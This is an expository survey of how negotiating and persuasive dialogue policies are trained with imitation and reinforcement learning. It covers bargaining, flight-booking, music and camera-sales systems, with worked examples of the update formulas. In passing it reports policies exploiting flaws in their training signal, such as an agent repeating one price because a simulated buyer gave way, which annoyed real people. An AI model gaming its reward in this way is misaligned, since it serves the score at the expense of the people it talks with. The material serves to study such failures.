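# Reinforcement learning for persuasive and negotiating dialogue policies, and its combination with supervised pretraining

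## Dialogue acts, policies and the two ways of training them

A negotiating or persuasive dialogue system is a program that talks with a person to reach a particular outcome, such as a sale price, a division of goods, a donation or a change of opinion. At each turn, the program chooses a move, such as holding out, asking for less or appealing to sympathy, and decides how to word it. The rule it uses to choose the move is called its dialogue policy.

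There are two main ways to train a dialogue policy. Supervised learning trains it to predict what people did in recorded conversations. In reinforcement learning, the policy holds its own conversations, each of which receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the moves that preceded high scores more probable. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) dates the first use of reinforcement learning in negotiation dialogue to 2005. Developers now commonly combine the two methods, starting with supervised learning.

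### A haggle over a television

He, Chen and colleagues paid crowdworkers to play buyers and sellers of goods advertised on Craigslist, and collected 6,682 conversations for *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018). One conversation is about a ten-year-old television with a new lamp, listed at $275. The buyer has a private target price of $192.

The buyer asks whether the television is still for sale and the seller says yes; both lines are labelled *greet*. A question about scratches is labelled *inquire*, and the seller's answer that there are none is *inform*. The buyer then says 275 is a little high for a set that old and suggests 150, which is labelled *propose(150)*. The seller offers 245 with free delivery, labelled *counter(245)*, and the buyer asks for delivery at 225, labelled *counter(225)*. The seller takes the deal and the buyer says thanks; both lines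 are labelled *agree*. Finally, they enter the price in the trading interface, which is recorded as *offer(225)* and *accept*.

These labels are dialogue acts. Stolcke and Ries, in *Dialogue Act Modeling for Automatic Tagging and Recognition of Conversational Speech*, describe them as units resembling speech acts, such as statements, questions, agreements and apologies. An act records the type of move but not its wording, so it sometimes loses details that matter. For example, *counter(245)* omits the free delivery that probably helped to close this sale. Labelling is also error-prone. On the conversations that Stolcke and Ries studied, human accuracy was 84%, and their model reached 71% from written transcripts. The set of acts also depends on the task. A program that asks for charitable donations needs acts such as a logical appeal or an emotional appeal, and has little use for *counter*.

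Dialogue-act labels let a designer separate the choice of move from its wording. In the system built by He et al., a parser turns the partner's sentence into an act, a manager chooses the act to answer with, and a generator finds a sentence for it. The manager is an act-level policy, choosing among fewer than ten kinds of act, with prices sorted into bins. A word-level policy instead chooses every word itself, from a vocabulary of almost 14,000, so the same parameters encode both strategy and grammar.

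Applying reinforcement learning only to the choice of dialogue acts limits how much it can damage the language of the replies. In *Towards Explainable and Controllable Open Domain Dialogue Generation with Dialogue Acts*, Xu, Wu and Wu (2018) froze the network that writes the sentences and used reinforcement learning only on the network that picks the acts, partly to stop the replies from diverging from human language. When reinforcement learning trains a word-level policy instead, the language can get worse while the reward rises, a failure called language drift.

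### The conversation as a decision process

Researchers usually describe the policy's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices. Frampton and Lemon (2009), in *Recent research advances in Reinforcement Learning in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, set out its parts for dialogue. A state *s* describes the conversation so far, and an action *a* is a move the system can make. A transition probability is the chance of reaching a particular next state after taking an action in the current state, and a reward *r* scores the result. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

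Designers choose what goes into the state. In *Reinforcement Learning of Argumentation Dialogue Policies in Negotiation*, Georgila and Traum modelled a florist and a grocer who share a shop and disagree about its temperature. They described the conversation by eight features, including who is speaking, which temperature each side last supported and whether an offer is pending. That makes 4,374 possible states, few enough for a table. Systems with neural networks can take in the whole history instead, as in Jiang, Samanta and colleagues' *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025). Neither kind of state includes the buyer's private limit of 192 dollars, so the seller's policy can infer it only from the buyer's behaviour.

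In a conversation, the transition to the next state depends on another person. If a seller asks for 245, the buyer may accept, haggle or leave. The same is true when someone books a restaurant table through a dialogue system, but there it hardly matters, because both sides want the table booked. The system collects a date, a time and a party size, and a typical reward, according to Georgila and Traum, is 100 points for every detail filled in and confirmed, minus 5 for every turn. In negotiation and persuasion, the user and the system do not share a common goal (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2019, *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System*). Their interests need not clash completely, since two people who value books and hats differently can both gain from a trade, but whether a move is good depends entirely on how the other side responds.

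That response can change. Georgila, Nelson and Traum (2014) point out in *Single-Agent vs. Multi-Agent Techniques for Concurrent Reinforcement Learning of Negotiation Dialogue Policies* that ordinary reinforcement learning assumes an environment that behaves in a fixed way. This assumption is reasonable for someone reserving a flight, but much less so for negotiators, who may change their whole strategy to punish an arrogant opponent.

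### Terminal and process rewards

The policy receives a terminal reward once, when the conversation ends. He and colleagues used one for the Craigslist negotiations. The seller's score is 1 at the listing price, the buyer's is 1 at the private target, and both are 0 at the midpoint of the two prices. Each score changes linearly in between. For the television, the midpoint is 233.50, so the deal at 225 is worth about 0.20 to the buyer and −0.20 to the seller. If they reach no deal, the reward is −1, which is much worse than a slightly bad deal.

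A terminal reward scores all the turns of a conversation together, so a good final score can credit a tactless remark as well as the skilful recovery from it. A process reward scores each turn separately. In *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for handling upset users, a simulator updates the user's emotional state after every reply. During training, a reply earns reward if it leaves the user calmer or more willing to engage. Evaluation uses only the final outcome.

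A policy can collect process rewards while neglecting the outcome, and even a small process reward can influence its behaviour. Georgila and Traum gave their florist 800 points for a low temperature and 400 for a compromise, and took off 10 points for each action by either party. Some of the simulated grocers would have yielded completely after enough argument, but the florist policies trained against them still settled for the compromise. Georgila and Traum suspect, but did not test, that the 10-point deduction was responsible, because agreeing early lost fewer points than continuing to argue.

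Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, tried to balance turn-level and terminal rewards in a sales agent. The turn-level rewards covered repetition, length and tone, and the terminal reward covered the sale and compliance with regulations. A baseline that simply added the rewards together had a conversion rate of 21.5%, slightly below the 22.2% of the supervised model it started from. Their method, which rescales each kind of reward separately before combining them, reached 24.4%. It still reached 24.1% without the separate rescaling, so most of the gain seems to come from something else in the set-up. All these results are from simulated customers.

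### Imitation

Suppose that in a recorded conversation a person in state sₜ made move aₜ. The supervised loss, or cross-entropy, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. In words: take the probability that the policy gave to the move the person really made, take its logarithm, add these up over all turns, and reverse the sign. A human move to which the policy gave probability 1 costs nothing. One at 0.3 costs 1.20, and one at 0.1 costs 2.30. Training adjusts θ to bring the total down, and the total is lowest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If people in a certain position conceded six times in ten, countered three times and insisted once, then a sufficiently flexible policy ends up at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

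This produces a policy that acts like a competent average of the people in the recordings, so their skill limits it. Most people have no training in negotiation, as Zhan and colleagues note, and because the loss doesn't include the outcome of the conversation, it rewards copying a hasty concession as much as copying a shrewd refusal. Xu and colleagues add that a policy trained this way picks each act without accounting for its later effects.

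### Learning from the outcome

Reinforcement learning puts the outcome in. The policy holds a conversation, choosing its moves at random according to its own probabilities, and receives a reward r at the end. The policy-gradient update is then

θ ← θ + η (r − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ)

The symbol ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) stands for the direction in which to change the parameters so that move aₜ becomes more probable. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The baseline b is an estimate of the usual reward; He and colleagues use the average so far. If a conversation went better than usual, every move in it becomes more likely, and if it went worse, less likely. (He and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, which would drive the reward down.)

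Setting r − b to 1 and replacing the policy's own moves with those of the people in the recordings turns the formula into a gradient step on the supervised loss. Reinforcement learning differs from imitation in that it trains on the policy's own moves and weights them by how the dialogue turned out, instead of weighting every move equally.

### Concede, counter or insist

An example with invented numbers shows the update at work. The seller of the television has asked for 245 dollars and the buyer has answered 225. The policy can concede and take 225, counter with a price in between, or insist, which in the terms of He and colleagues means repeating its previous offer. After the supervised stage it does these with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Against a simulated partner, a model that plays the buyer, the three acts bring average rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected reward is

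0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.51

and that figure serves as the baseline. An act's reward minus the baseline is its advantage: −0.11 for conceding, 0.09 for countering, 0.39 for insisting.

The policy gives each act a raw score, called its logit. An act's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, derives how a single conversation changes the logits. If the chosen act had probability P and the learning rate is η, its logit changes by η(1 − P) times the advantage, and every other logit changes by −η times its own act's probability times the advantage. For example, suppose the policy insists, the learning rate is 1 and the advantage is 0.39. The logit for insisting rises by 0.351, the logits for conceding and countering fall by 0.234 and 0.117, and the probability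 of insisting rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

However, the policy insists in only one conversation out of ten. The change in an act's logit, averaged over all the acts the policy might choose, is that act's probability times its advantage. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) gives a short proof.

| Act | Probability before | Reward | Advantage | Expected change in logit | Probability after |
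|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0.60 | 0.4 | −0.11 | −0.066 | 0.58 |
| Counter | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.32 |
| Insist | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.039 | 0.11 |

(The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding.) One step raises the expected reward from 0.510 to about 0.517. With enough steps, the policy almost always insists and its reward approaches 0.9.

Insisting has more than four times the advantage of countering, but its logit moves less than one and a half times as far because the policy so rarely insists. If the supervised policy almost never makes an act, that act's logit barely moves, however high its reward would be. This is one good reason to start with imitation, which makes sensible moves probable enough for reinforcement learning to try them and reinforce them. It also means that much of what reinforcement learning can discover in a reasonable time depends on the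 recordings. Many systems also deliberately keep the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy more the further its probabilities move from those of a reference policy.

The baseline changes the update from each conversation but leaves the average over many conversations the same. A conversation in which the policy concedes and earns 0.4 lowers the logit for conceding by 0.044 with the baseline, but would raise it by 0.16 without one, simply because 0.4 is positive. Without the baseline, far more of the individual updates go in the wrong direction.

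### When the partner is not a person

Suppose real buyers react to concessions and counter-offers as the simulated partner did, but half of them leave when the seller repeats a price, and a lost deal scores −1. The policy that learned always to insist, which scored 0.9 in training, would then average 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, while the supervised policy would average 0.415. If training had used the real buyers' reactions, the first step would have moved the probabilities to about 0.59, 0.31 and 0.09, away from insisting and towards the counter-offer. Countering scores higher than insisting once about 16% of buyers leave, and above about 28% the first training step already makes insisting less probable.

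He and colleagues saw this problem when they tested with people. Their simulated partner was a supervised model of human bargaining, and it often agreed after a few turns of insistence. The agent they rewarded for a good price learned to keep repeating the same offer, which annoyed the people who later bargained with it.

Training with people from the start is impractical mainly because it takes so many dialogues. Georgila and Traum say thousands are needed, and ran 20,000 training iterations for each of their policies; He and colleagues trained for 5,000 conversations. Early in training, the policy also tries moves that make no sense, and Frampton and Lemon doubt that real users can be expected to put up with them. Companies also take a risk when they expose customers to a half-trained agent, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason for their simulator. In the older systems, the simulated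 partner and the policy exchanged only dialogue acts, because acts are far easier to generate than sentences.

A policy adapts to the partner it trains against. One of Georgila and Traum's simulated grocers kept a hidden count of the florist's arguments and accepted a compromise when the count reached four. Florist policies trained against this grocer learned to keep arguing until it gave way. Those trained against a more accommodating grocer, who wanted the compromise all along, earned about 400 points with that kind of partner and about −610 with the stubborn one. Georgila, Nelson and Traum conclude that a good simulated negotiator is as hard to build as a good policy, because the user is a negotiator too. They instead had two policies learn at the same time by bargaining with each other. Training in which copies or variants of a model converse with one another is called self-play. It removes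 the need for a separate simulator but doesn't make the partner any more like a human.

Large language models have made simulated partners fluent and perhaps too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated partners with real people in customer-service tasks and finds the simulated ones wordier and more uniformly polite. Short turns made up 15.3% of the human turns, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

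For persuasion, the more serious evidence comes from *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026), which draws on 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, with payment records. Chen sampled these conversations, had a language model write the customer's next reply at some point in each, and compared it with the real one. Among customers who did not end up buying, 25.1% of real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45% of real replies showed the customer weighing the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. Training a policy on the simulated reactions would therefore reward pitching far more than real customers would. Chen measured single replies and trained no agent, so the size of the harm in a full training run is still a guess, but its direction is the same as in the television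 example.

Telling the simulator that it may lose interest did not solve the problem. It resisted more when playing any customer, including those who went on to buy. Training the simulator on human data may work better. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing language model beat its untrained starting point 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The one trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58% of the time. These were general-purpose assistants, whose users want to be helped, and someone deciding whether to spend money is presumably harder to imitate.

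Jiang and colleagues propose training the policy without a simulator. In their scheme, a company deploys the policy, logs a batch of real conversations with their outcomes, and fits a model that predicts the eventual reward of any candidate reply. The company then uses those predictions to train the policy and deploys it again. They tested the scheme on six negotiation tasks, with a language model as the other negotiator in each.

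## How supervised learning came to be the first stage

Jiang and colleagues' proposal to train on logged conversations instead of a simulator revives an idea from earlier systems that booked flights and recommended restaurants. The practice of putting supervised learning before reinforcement learning also goes back to those systems. Their developers were short of data, because recorded conversations were expensive and covered only a tiny part of what might happen in the next one.

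### Flight bookings and unrecorded states

*Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning of Dialogue Policies from Fixed Data Sets* (Henderson, Lemon and Georgila, 2008) used the COMMUNICATOR corpus, in which people book flights by talking to one of eight automated systems. The part it used has 1,683 dialogues and 74 different system actions, such as asking for the destination city. The paper's description of the conversation allowed more than 10³⁸⁶ possible states. In 61% of the systems' turns, the state occurred only once in the data.

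They used the recordings to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* through the end of the dialogue. The reward depended mostly on whether the user got the booking and how the user rated the system afterwards. Because there were so many states, they computed Q as a weighted sum of the state's features, so that evidence from one state also informed the estimates for similar ones.

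The obvious policy, picking the action with the highest Q, almost never chose what the original systems had chosen. It made closing moves at the start of a conversation and kept asking for information the user had already given. Henderson and colleagues suggest that closing moves looked good because the original systems made them only in conversations that were already going well. After an early closing move, the conversation was in a state unlike any in the data, where the estimates of Q were even less reliable. Because the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings, it could not try a bad move, score poorly and learn to avoid it, as a policy that practises can.

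Their solution adds a second estimate, S(s, a), which is the probability that one of the original systems, picked at random, would take action *a* in state *s*. This is plain imitation. Let P be the probability that an action leads to a state the data cover, and let *u* be a low reward assumed for any state they don't cover. The action's expected reward is then roughly

P × Q(s, a) + (1 − P) × u = u + P × (Q(s, a) − u)

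P is roughly proportional to S(s, a), because the recordings show the consequences of the actions that the original systems often took. Everything else in the expression is the same for every action in a given state, so the policy can rank actions by

Q_hybrid(s, a) = S(s, a) × (Q(s, a) − u)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original systems ask for the date with probability 0.6, confirm the destination with probability 0.3 and offer a flight immediately with probability 0.01. The estimated rewards are 100, 140 and 180. Reinforcement learning alone would offer the flight, even though that estimate is based on almost no data. With *u* at 0, the hybrid scores are 60, 42 and 1.8, so the policy asks for the date, as imitation would. With *u* at 80, the scores are 12, 18 and 1, so the policy confirms the destination, which is still fairly common and has a higher estimated reward than asking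 for the date. The flight offer has the highest score only if *u* rises to about 139.

Henderson and colleagues tested the policies on simulated users built from other parts of the corpus. A dialogue earned 25 points for each of four details collected and another 25 for each one confirmed, and lost one point for each system action. The maximum score was 197. Reinforcement learning alone scored 34.9, imitation alone 138.3 and the best hybrid 140.3. The hybrid's lead over imitation was statistically significant but small, and came mainly from shorter dialogues.

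The original systems averaged 127.1 on the same measure when their dialogues, like the hybrid's, stopped after the first flight offer. Imitation alone therefore accounts for about 11 of the 13 points by which the hybrid beat them. A policy that imitates the eight systems can outperform their average because they made different mistakes, and following the majority avoids many of them.

The small contribution from reinforcement learning also depended on careful labelling. In *Hybrid Reinforcement/Supervised Learning for Dialogue Policies from COMMUNICATOR data*, a preliminary 2005 version of the work that used 697 dialogues, pure imitation scored best. Henderson and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's later contribution to better annotation of which details the user had given and confirmed.

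They also report a test with real users, for which the hybrid policy was moved to a town-information system. Users believed they had completed their task in 81.8% of cases with the hybrid policy, compared with 67.6% with a hand-written one. The test didn't include an imitation-only policy, so it can't show whether the reinforcement learning helped.

Their most influential recommendation for later practice was probably to start exploration from a policy already known to be good, and to learn that policy from recordings. A policy that chose at random averaged −66 on their measure, and they calculated that exploring such a huge space from there would take an impractical number of conversations.

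### Choosing music for a driver

A fixed set of recorded dialogues contains the best policy only if someone followed it. Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, therefore built a simulator from recorded dialogues and used reinforcement learning to search for better policies in it.

Their system helped a driver find songs in a large database. No such system existed yet, so they collected data with a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Six "wizards" served 21 people in a driving simulator. The wizards had to decide when to stop asking questions and present results, and whether to read the results aloud or show them on a screen. They were not especially good at this. For example, when a user asked for the song "Layla" during the driving task, one wizard displayed 142 versions on the screen.

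Supervised learning on the wizards' choices produced a rule to read out lists of fewer than four results and show longer lists on the screen. It found no pattern in when the wizards chose to present results, so the imitation policy presented them at random 48% of the time and otherwise followed hand-written rules.

The simulated user was another supervised model, trained on how people had replied to the wizards. A quarter of the possible pairs of system act and user reply never occurred in this small data set, so Rieser and Lemon grouped similar system acts and let the simulated user give any reply that people had made to an act in the same group. They tested the finished policy on a second simulator, built by a different method, so that it could not succeed just by exploiting quirks of the first.

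They also learned the reward from data, by fitting a formula to the users' ratings of how easy the task had been:

Task ease = −20.2 × dialogue length + 11.8 × task completion + 8.7 × presentation score

Another curve related the presentation score to the number of songs presented, and the best on-screen list had about 15 songs. The formula explained only 14% of the variation in the ratings, but formulas refitted to the later user tests showed the same tendencies for length and presentation.

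After about 20,000 simulated dialogues, 17 people tried both policies, typing their requests.

| Measure | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, simulated users | −1,741.3 | 44.06 |
| Average reward, real users | −628.2 | 37.62 |
| Songs shown on screen, real users | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Turns, real users | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Task ease, rated by real users | 4.78 | 5.51 |

The rewards greatly exaggerate the difference. The reward for presenting a list falls more and more steeply as the list gets longer, and in one simulated dialogue a single list of well over a hundred songs brought the total reward to about −18,700. The user ratings are a better measure and show a moderate improvement. Users found the task easier and were more willing to use the system again. The imitation policy was also a weak baseline because it had no learned rule for when to present a list.

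The learned policy did about as well with real users as in simulation, which is encouraging for training on a simulated partner built from a small data set. But drivers want such a system to succeed, so the result is little evidence of how well a simulated bargainer would stand in for a real one.

Rieser and Lemon did not use imitation as the starting point for reinforcement learning. It supplied the partner and the policy to beat.

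### Pre-training and then practice

By 2016 neural networks had made it easy to train the same policy first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, since only the training objective has to change. *End-to-end LSTM-based dialog control optimized with supervised and reinforcement learning* (Williams and Zweig, 2016) did this for a system that places phone calls. The reward was 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, slightly discounted for longer dialogues. Some runs that started from random parameters had still not discovered certain necessary sequences of actions after 10,000 simulated dialogues. Imitating just one to ten example dialogues beforehand made reinforcement learning faster and more consistent.

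After every reinforcement-learning update, Williams and Zweig checked whether the policy still reproduced their examples, and if it didn't, they ran supervised learning again until it did. This suits a developer who has written the examples and wants the system to follow them, but it would be a bad way to train a negotiator if the examples contained poor bargaining.

Fatemi, El Asri and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Networks with Two-Stage Training for Dialogue Systems*, borrowed the two-stage design from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. On a restaurant-search task, their policy needed about 6,000 simulated dialogues to converge without pre-training, 5,000 after reinforcement learning on recorded dialogues, and 3,000 when they added supervised learning to that pre-training. Imitating all 2,118 recorded dialogues worked about as well as imitating only the 706 that an expert had given the top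 rating. Even the lower-rated dialogues contained many sensible moves, and later reinforcement learning could correct the others.

The second stage also improved the policy in *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Task success rose, dialogues became shorter, and human judges gave the system's turns higher ratings. The judges read the system's conversations with a simulated user and did not talk to the system themselves.

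In *Sample-efficient Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Supervised Data for Dialogue Management*, Su, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) compared three methods of using such recordings. They had 720 conversations between real users and an existing restaurant-information system, and trained on two thirds of them.

Pre-training is the familiar method, in which the policy first learns to imitate the recordings and then switches to reinforcement learning. The policy had a reasonable success rate at the start, got worse when reinforcement learning began, and overtook the purely supervised policy after 400 dialogues. Su and colleagues suspect that the parameters that suit imitation are far from those that suit reinforcement learning, and that the policy loses some of its skill as training moves it from one set to the other.

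Another method starts from random parameters but keeps the recordings in a separate pool, which new conversations never overwrite. Each update draws 64 examples from this pool and adds their supervised loss to the reinforcement-learning objective. Training then minimises

L_total(θ) = −J(θ) + λ₁ L(θ; D) + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

where J is the expected reward, L(θ; D) is the cross-entropy on the sampled examples D, and the last term discourages large parameters. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 10 and 0.01. The supervised term pulls the policy towards the recorded moves throughout training, much as a KL penalty pulls it towards a reference policy. It made learning clearly faster than reinforcement learning from scratch, although it could not provide a competent policy for the first conversations.

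Combining the two worked best. Pre-training gave the policy a good start, and the supervised term reduced the loss of skill that followed.

These comparisons used simulated users whom the system understood perfectly. The advantage of pre-training also depended on the learning algorithm. When Su and colleagues tried another algorithm, the pre-trained policy began well but then learned more slowly than one with random initial parameters.

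### Four reasons to begin with imitation, and the cost

Supervised pretraining reduces the number of bad early conversations. Su and colleagues say that a policy learning from scratch will inevitably give its first users an unacceptable experience. Fatemi and colleagues' pre-trained policy already chose only valid actions when reinforcement learning began. This benefit matters much less if the policy is trained with a simulator, as most negotiating systems are, because a bad conversation then wastes only computing time.

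Supervised learning gives a policy sensible moves to start from, so it needs less exploration and a shorter period of reinforcement learning. Williams and Zweig found this, as did Fatemi and colleagues. The size of the benefit varies, and the supervised stage added little for a small planner that chooses dialogue acts for a large language model.

Word-level policies can drift away from human language during reinforcement learning. Earlier task systems faced little risk of this because they mostly chose among fixed actions or sentence templates. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained word-level negotiators and found that their messages diverged from human language when both sides learned at once. To prevent this, they held one side fixed and interleaved supervised updates with the other side's reinforcement learning. Supervised learning thus has to teach the language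 at the start, and may have to continue during reinforcement learning to preserve it.

Henderson and colleagues had to train a separate model of the user, because the customer and the system do different jobs in flight booking. Lewis and colleagues didn't need one, because two people dividing a set of objects do the same job, and a model trained to imitate one can also play the other. They used a fixed copy of their supervised model as the partner. The risk, which He and colleagues ran into, is that the policy being trained exploits weaknesses in the model that imitates its partner.

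The drawback of starting with supervised learning is that the policy inherits average human habits. Averaging can help when speakers make different mistakes, as it did with the eight flight-booking systems, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most speakers share. The wizards' rule for showing songs set no upper limit on the length of a list, and the policy that imitated them had no limit either. In bargaining, the shared habit is giving way, and Lewis and colleagues found that the models they trained to imitate people were "overly willing to compromise".

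One way to reduce this drawback is to change the first stage. *Planning Like Human* (2024) uses a large language model to score each turn in recorded conversations, then trains on them with reinforcement learning instead of plain imitation. This way, a poor move counts for less than a good one, provided the language model can tell them apart.

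## Selling a camera with a reward learned from sales conversations

Researchers can use recorded conversations to build the simulated partner and the reward, even if the policy never imitates the recordings. Rieser and Lemon did this for a dialogue system that helped drivers choose music. In early work on negotiation, researchers wrote most of the simulated partner and the reward by hand.

Georgila and Traum learned only the order of their simulated partners' dialogue acts from 15 short dialogues between people playing the florist and the grocer. They wrote the rest themselves, including which temperature each partner would support, when it would give way and how many points each outcome was worth.

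Georgila (2013) wrote the negotiating partner entirely by hand in *Reinforcement Learning of Two-Issue Negotiation Dialogue Policies*. Two agents plan a party and must agree on the food and the day. One gets 200 points for Thai food but at most 80 for its favourite day, Friday. The other gets 200 for Sunday and at most 80 for its favourite food, Mexican. They can trade by choosing Thai food on a Sunday, which gives each of them 200. They can also argue, and an agent becomes ready to yield after hearing three "strong" arguments but never yields to "weak" ones. Learned policies with strong arguments averaged about 214 points, against 165 for their opponents. Those with weak arguments relied on the trade and averaged between 192 and 198, slightly less than their opponents.

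Neither study tested its policies with people. Both found that reinforcement learning can discover how to win an argument with a simulated partner when a programmer has specified what persuades that partner, so their results are not evidence about what persuades people.

### Three salespeople and five cameras

Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing*, based the dialogue partner and the reward on human sales conversations, then tested the policy on people. Three people who had worked in appliance stores played the salesperson and 19 others played customers, in 34 conversations that lasted a total of about 340 minutes. Before each conversation, the customer picked a favourite from a catalogue of five cameras and the feature that mattered most, such as price. The salesperson knew neither choice and always tried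 to sell camera A. The customer could buy any of the cameras, buy nothing or put off the decision.

The salespeople used framing, which here means describing a camera in emotionally charged words. One of them praised camera A for performing like a single-lens camera and still fitting in a pocket. This counts as positive framing of A, even though it left out price, which mattered most to that customer. *Construction and Analysis of a Persuasive Dialogue Corpus* (Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) analyzed the same conversations and found framing in about 30% of the salespeople's utterances. Framing was particularly good at predicting whether the salesperson persuaded the customer, while ordinary dialogue acts were better at predicting whether the customer was satisfied. A policy meant to persuade customers and leave them satisfied therefore needs to control both its framing and its dialogue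 acts.

### Thirteen moves

Each move available to the policy pairs a general dialogue act with a framing. There are nine acts, such as *inform*, *answer* and *question*, and eleven framings: positive or negative for each of the five cameras, or none. Of the 99 possible pairs, Hiraoka and colleagues kept the 13 that each made up at least 0.5% of the salespeople's moves.

Seven of the 13 moves have no framing: the policy can inform, answer, ask, make a commitment, direct the customer to do something, hand over the turn or close the conversation. The other six inform or answer while praising camera A or B, inform while praising E, or inform while criticising A. The policy can therefore criticise camera A, which it has to sell, but not the rival cameras, even though a salesperson in the recordings did criticise B. This filter is a crude form of imitation, because it rules out whatever people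 rarely did, whether or not it worked. Otherwise the policy copies nothing from the salespeople, since it has no supervised stage and learns which move to make entirely by practising.

### The simulated customer

The policy trains against a statistical model of the customers in the recordings. At every turn, the model generates the customer's next dialogue act and determines, for each camera, whether the customer is now convinced that the camera meets their most important requirement. Both outputs depend on their own previous values, the policy's latest move and the customer's original favourite camera. Hiraoka and colleagues fitted the model's probabilities by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting categories.

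This simulated customer has almost no memory of earlier turns and never decides whether to buy. A separate model, which is part of the reward, estimates that decision.

### Three scores in one reward

The reward at turn *t* is the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1:

rₜ = (Satₜ + PSₜ + Nₜ) / 3

| Score | What it represents | What the estimate uses |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Sat | The customer's rating of the conversation, from 1 to 5, rescaled | How often the policy asks questions and makes commitments |
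| Persuasion success, PS | Whether the customer ends up choosing camera A | Time elapsed, the original favourite, and which cameras have convinced the customer |
| Naturalness, N | How usual this turn is in human sales conversations | The probability of this turn's acts and framing, given those of the turn before |

Hiraoka and colleagues trained models on the recordings to predict the first two scores, using the customers' final ratings and decisions as the correct answers. They calculated naturalness without a questionnaire, by counting how often each move follows another. This score measures only the order of the moves, not their wording.

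Hiraoka and colleagues call the system cooperative because its reward counts the customer's goal as well as the seller's. But because the scores are added together, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Leaving naturalness aside, the system earns a third of a point if a customer is fully satisfied but doesn't buy camera A, and the same if a customer buys it but is thoroughly dissatisfied. Later systems that ask for charitable donations also combine several scores into one reward.

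Another weakness of the satisfaction score is that it depends only on how often the policy makes two kinds of move. A policy can raise its score by changing how often it makes them, even if a real customer would be no happier.

### Learning what each move is worth

The training method, neural fitted Q iteration, estimates Q(s, a) from new practice conversations. Henderson and colleagues also estimated Q(s, a) for flight bookings, but from fixed recordings.

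For each turn of a conversation, the method computes a target:

target = r + 0.9 × (highest Q among the moves available in the next state)

It then refits a small neural network so that its estimates come closer to the targets, and uses the new estimates in the next batch of conversations. The discount factor, 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. Hiraoka and colleagues ran 200 batches of 50 conversations, 10,000 in all. During training, the policy chose a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move with the highest estimate. After training, it always chose the move with the highest estimate.

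They also tried giving the reward only when the conversation closed. Learning took much longer and the policy performed worse. They don't explain this, but the formula for the target suggests a reason. If every turn before the last has a reward of zero, the first refit can teach the network something useful only about the last move. Each later refit carries that information back one more turn, introducing errors along the way. In a ten-turn conversation, the discount also shrinks the final reward to about 39% of its size at the opening move. Yang and colleagues avoided this shrinking in their 2026 sales agent by not discounting the terminal reward.

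Because the policy was rewarded at every turn, the models of satisfaction and persuasion had to score unfinished conversations, although they had been trained on complete ones. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that the models are not guaranteed to do this well. The scores are also never negative, so in principle the policy can increase its total reward by keeping the customer talking, whereas Georgila and Traum's 10-point deduction for every action favoured finishing early.

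### Why naturalness did not improve

Hiraoka and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each of three policies. One chose at random among the 13 moves, one had learned with only the seven unframed moves, and one had learned with all 13, including the framed ones. Both learned policies earned much more reward than the random one, mostly through higher satisfaction. Only the policy with framing also beat the random one on persuasion success, but it did no better than the random one on naturalness.

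They suggest that this happened because naturalness varied less than the other two scores. Each score has a weight of one third, but a policy learns from how much the total differs between its choices. If the most natural move scores only slightly higher on naturalness than the least natural one, that difference hardly affects the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a move raises naturalness by 0.05 and lowers predicted persuasion success by 0.10. The reward changes by (0.05 − 0.10) / 3, or about −0.017, so the policy learns to avoid the move. Dividing each score by its standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) can reverse this. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for naturalness and 0.40 for persuasion success, the gain becomes 1 and the loss 0.25, so the policy learns to prefer the move.

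Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues (2015) made this correction in *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*. They measured the mean and standard deviation of each score over 60,000 simulated conversation turns with random moves, then subtracted the mean from each score and divided by the standard deviation. When people used the new system, naturalness was higher than in the earlier test. The correction probably caused the increase, but most of the participants were new and the system had changed in other ways.

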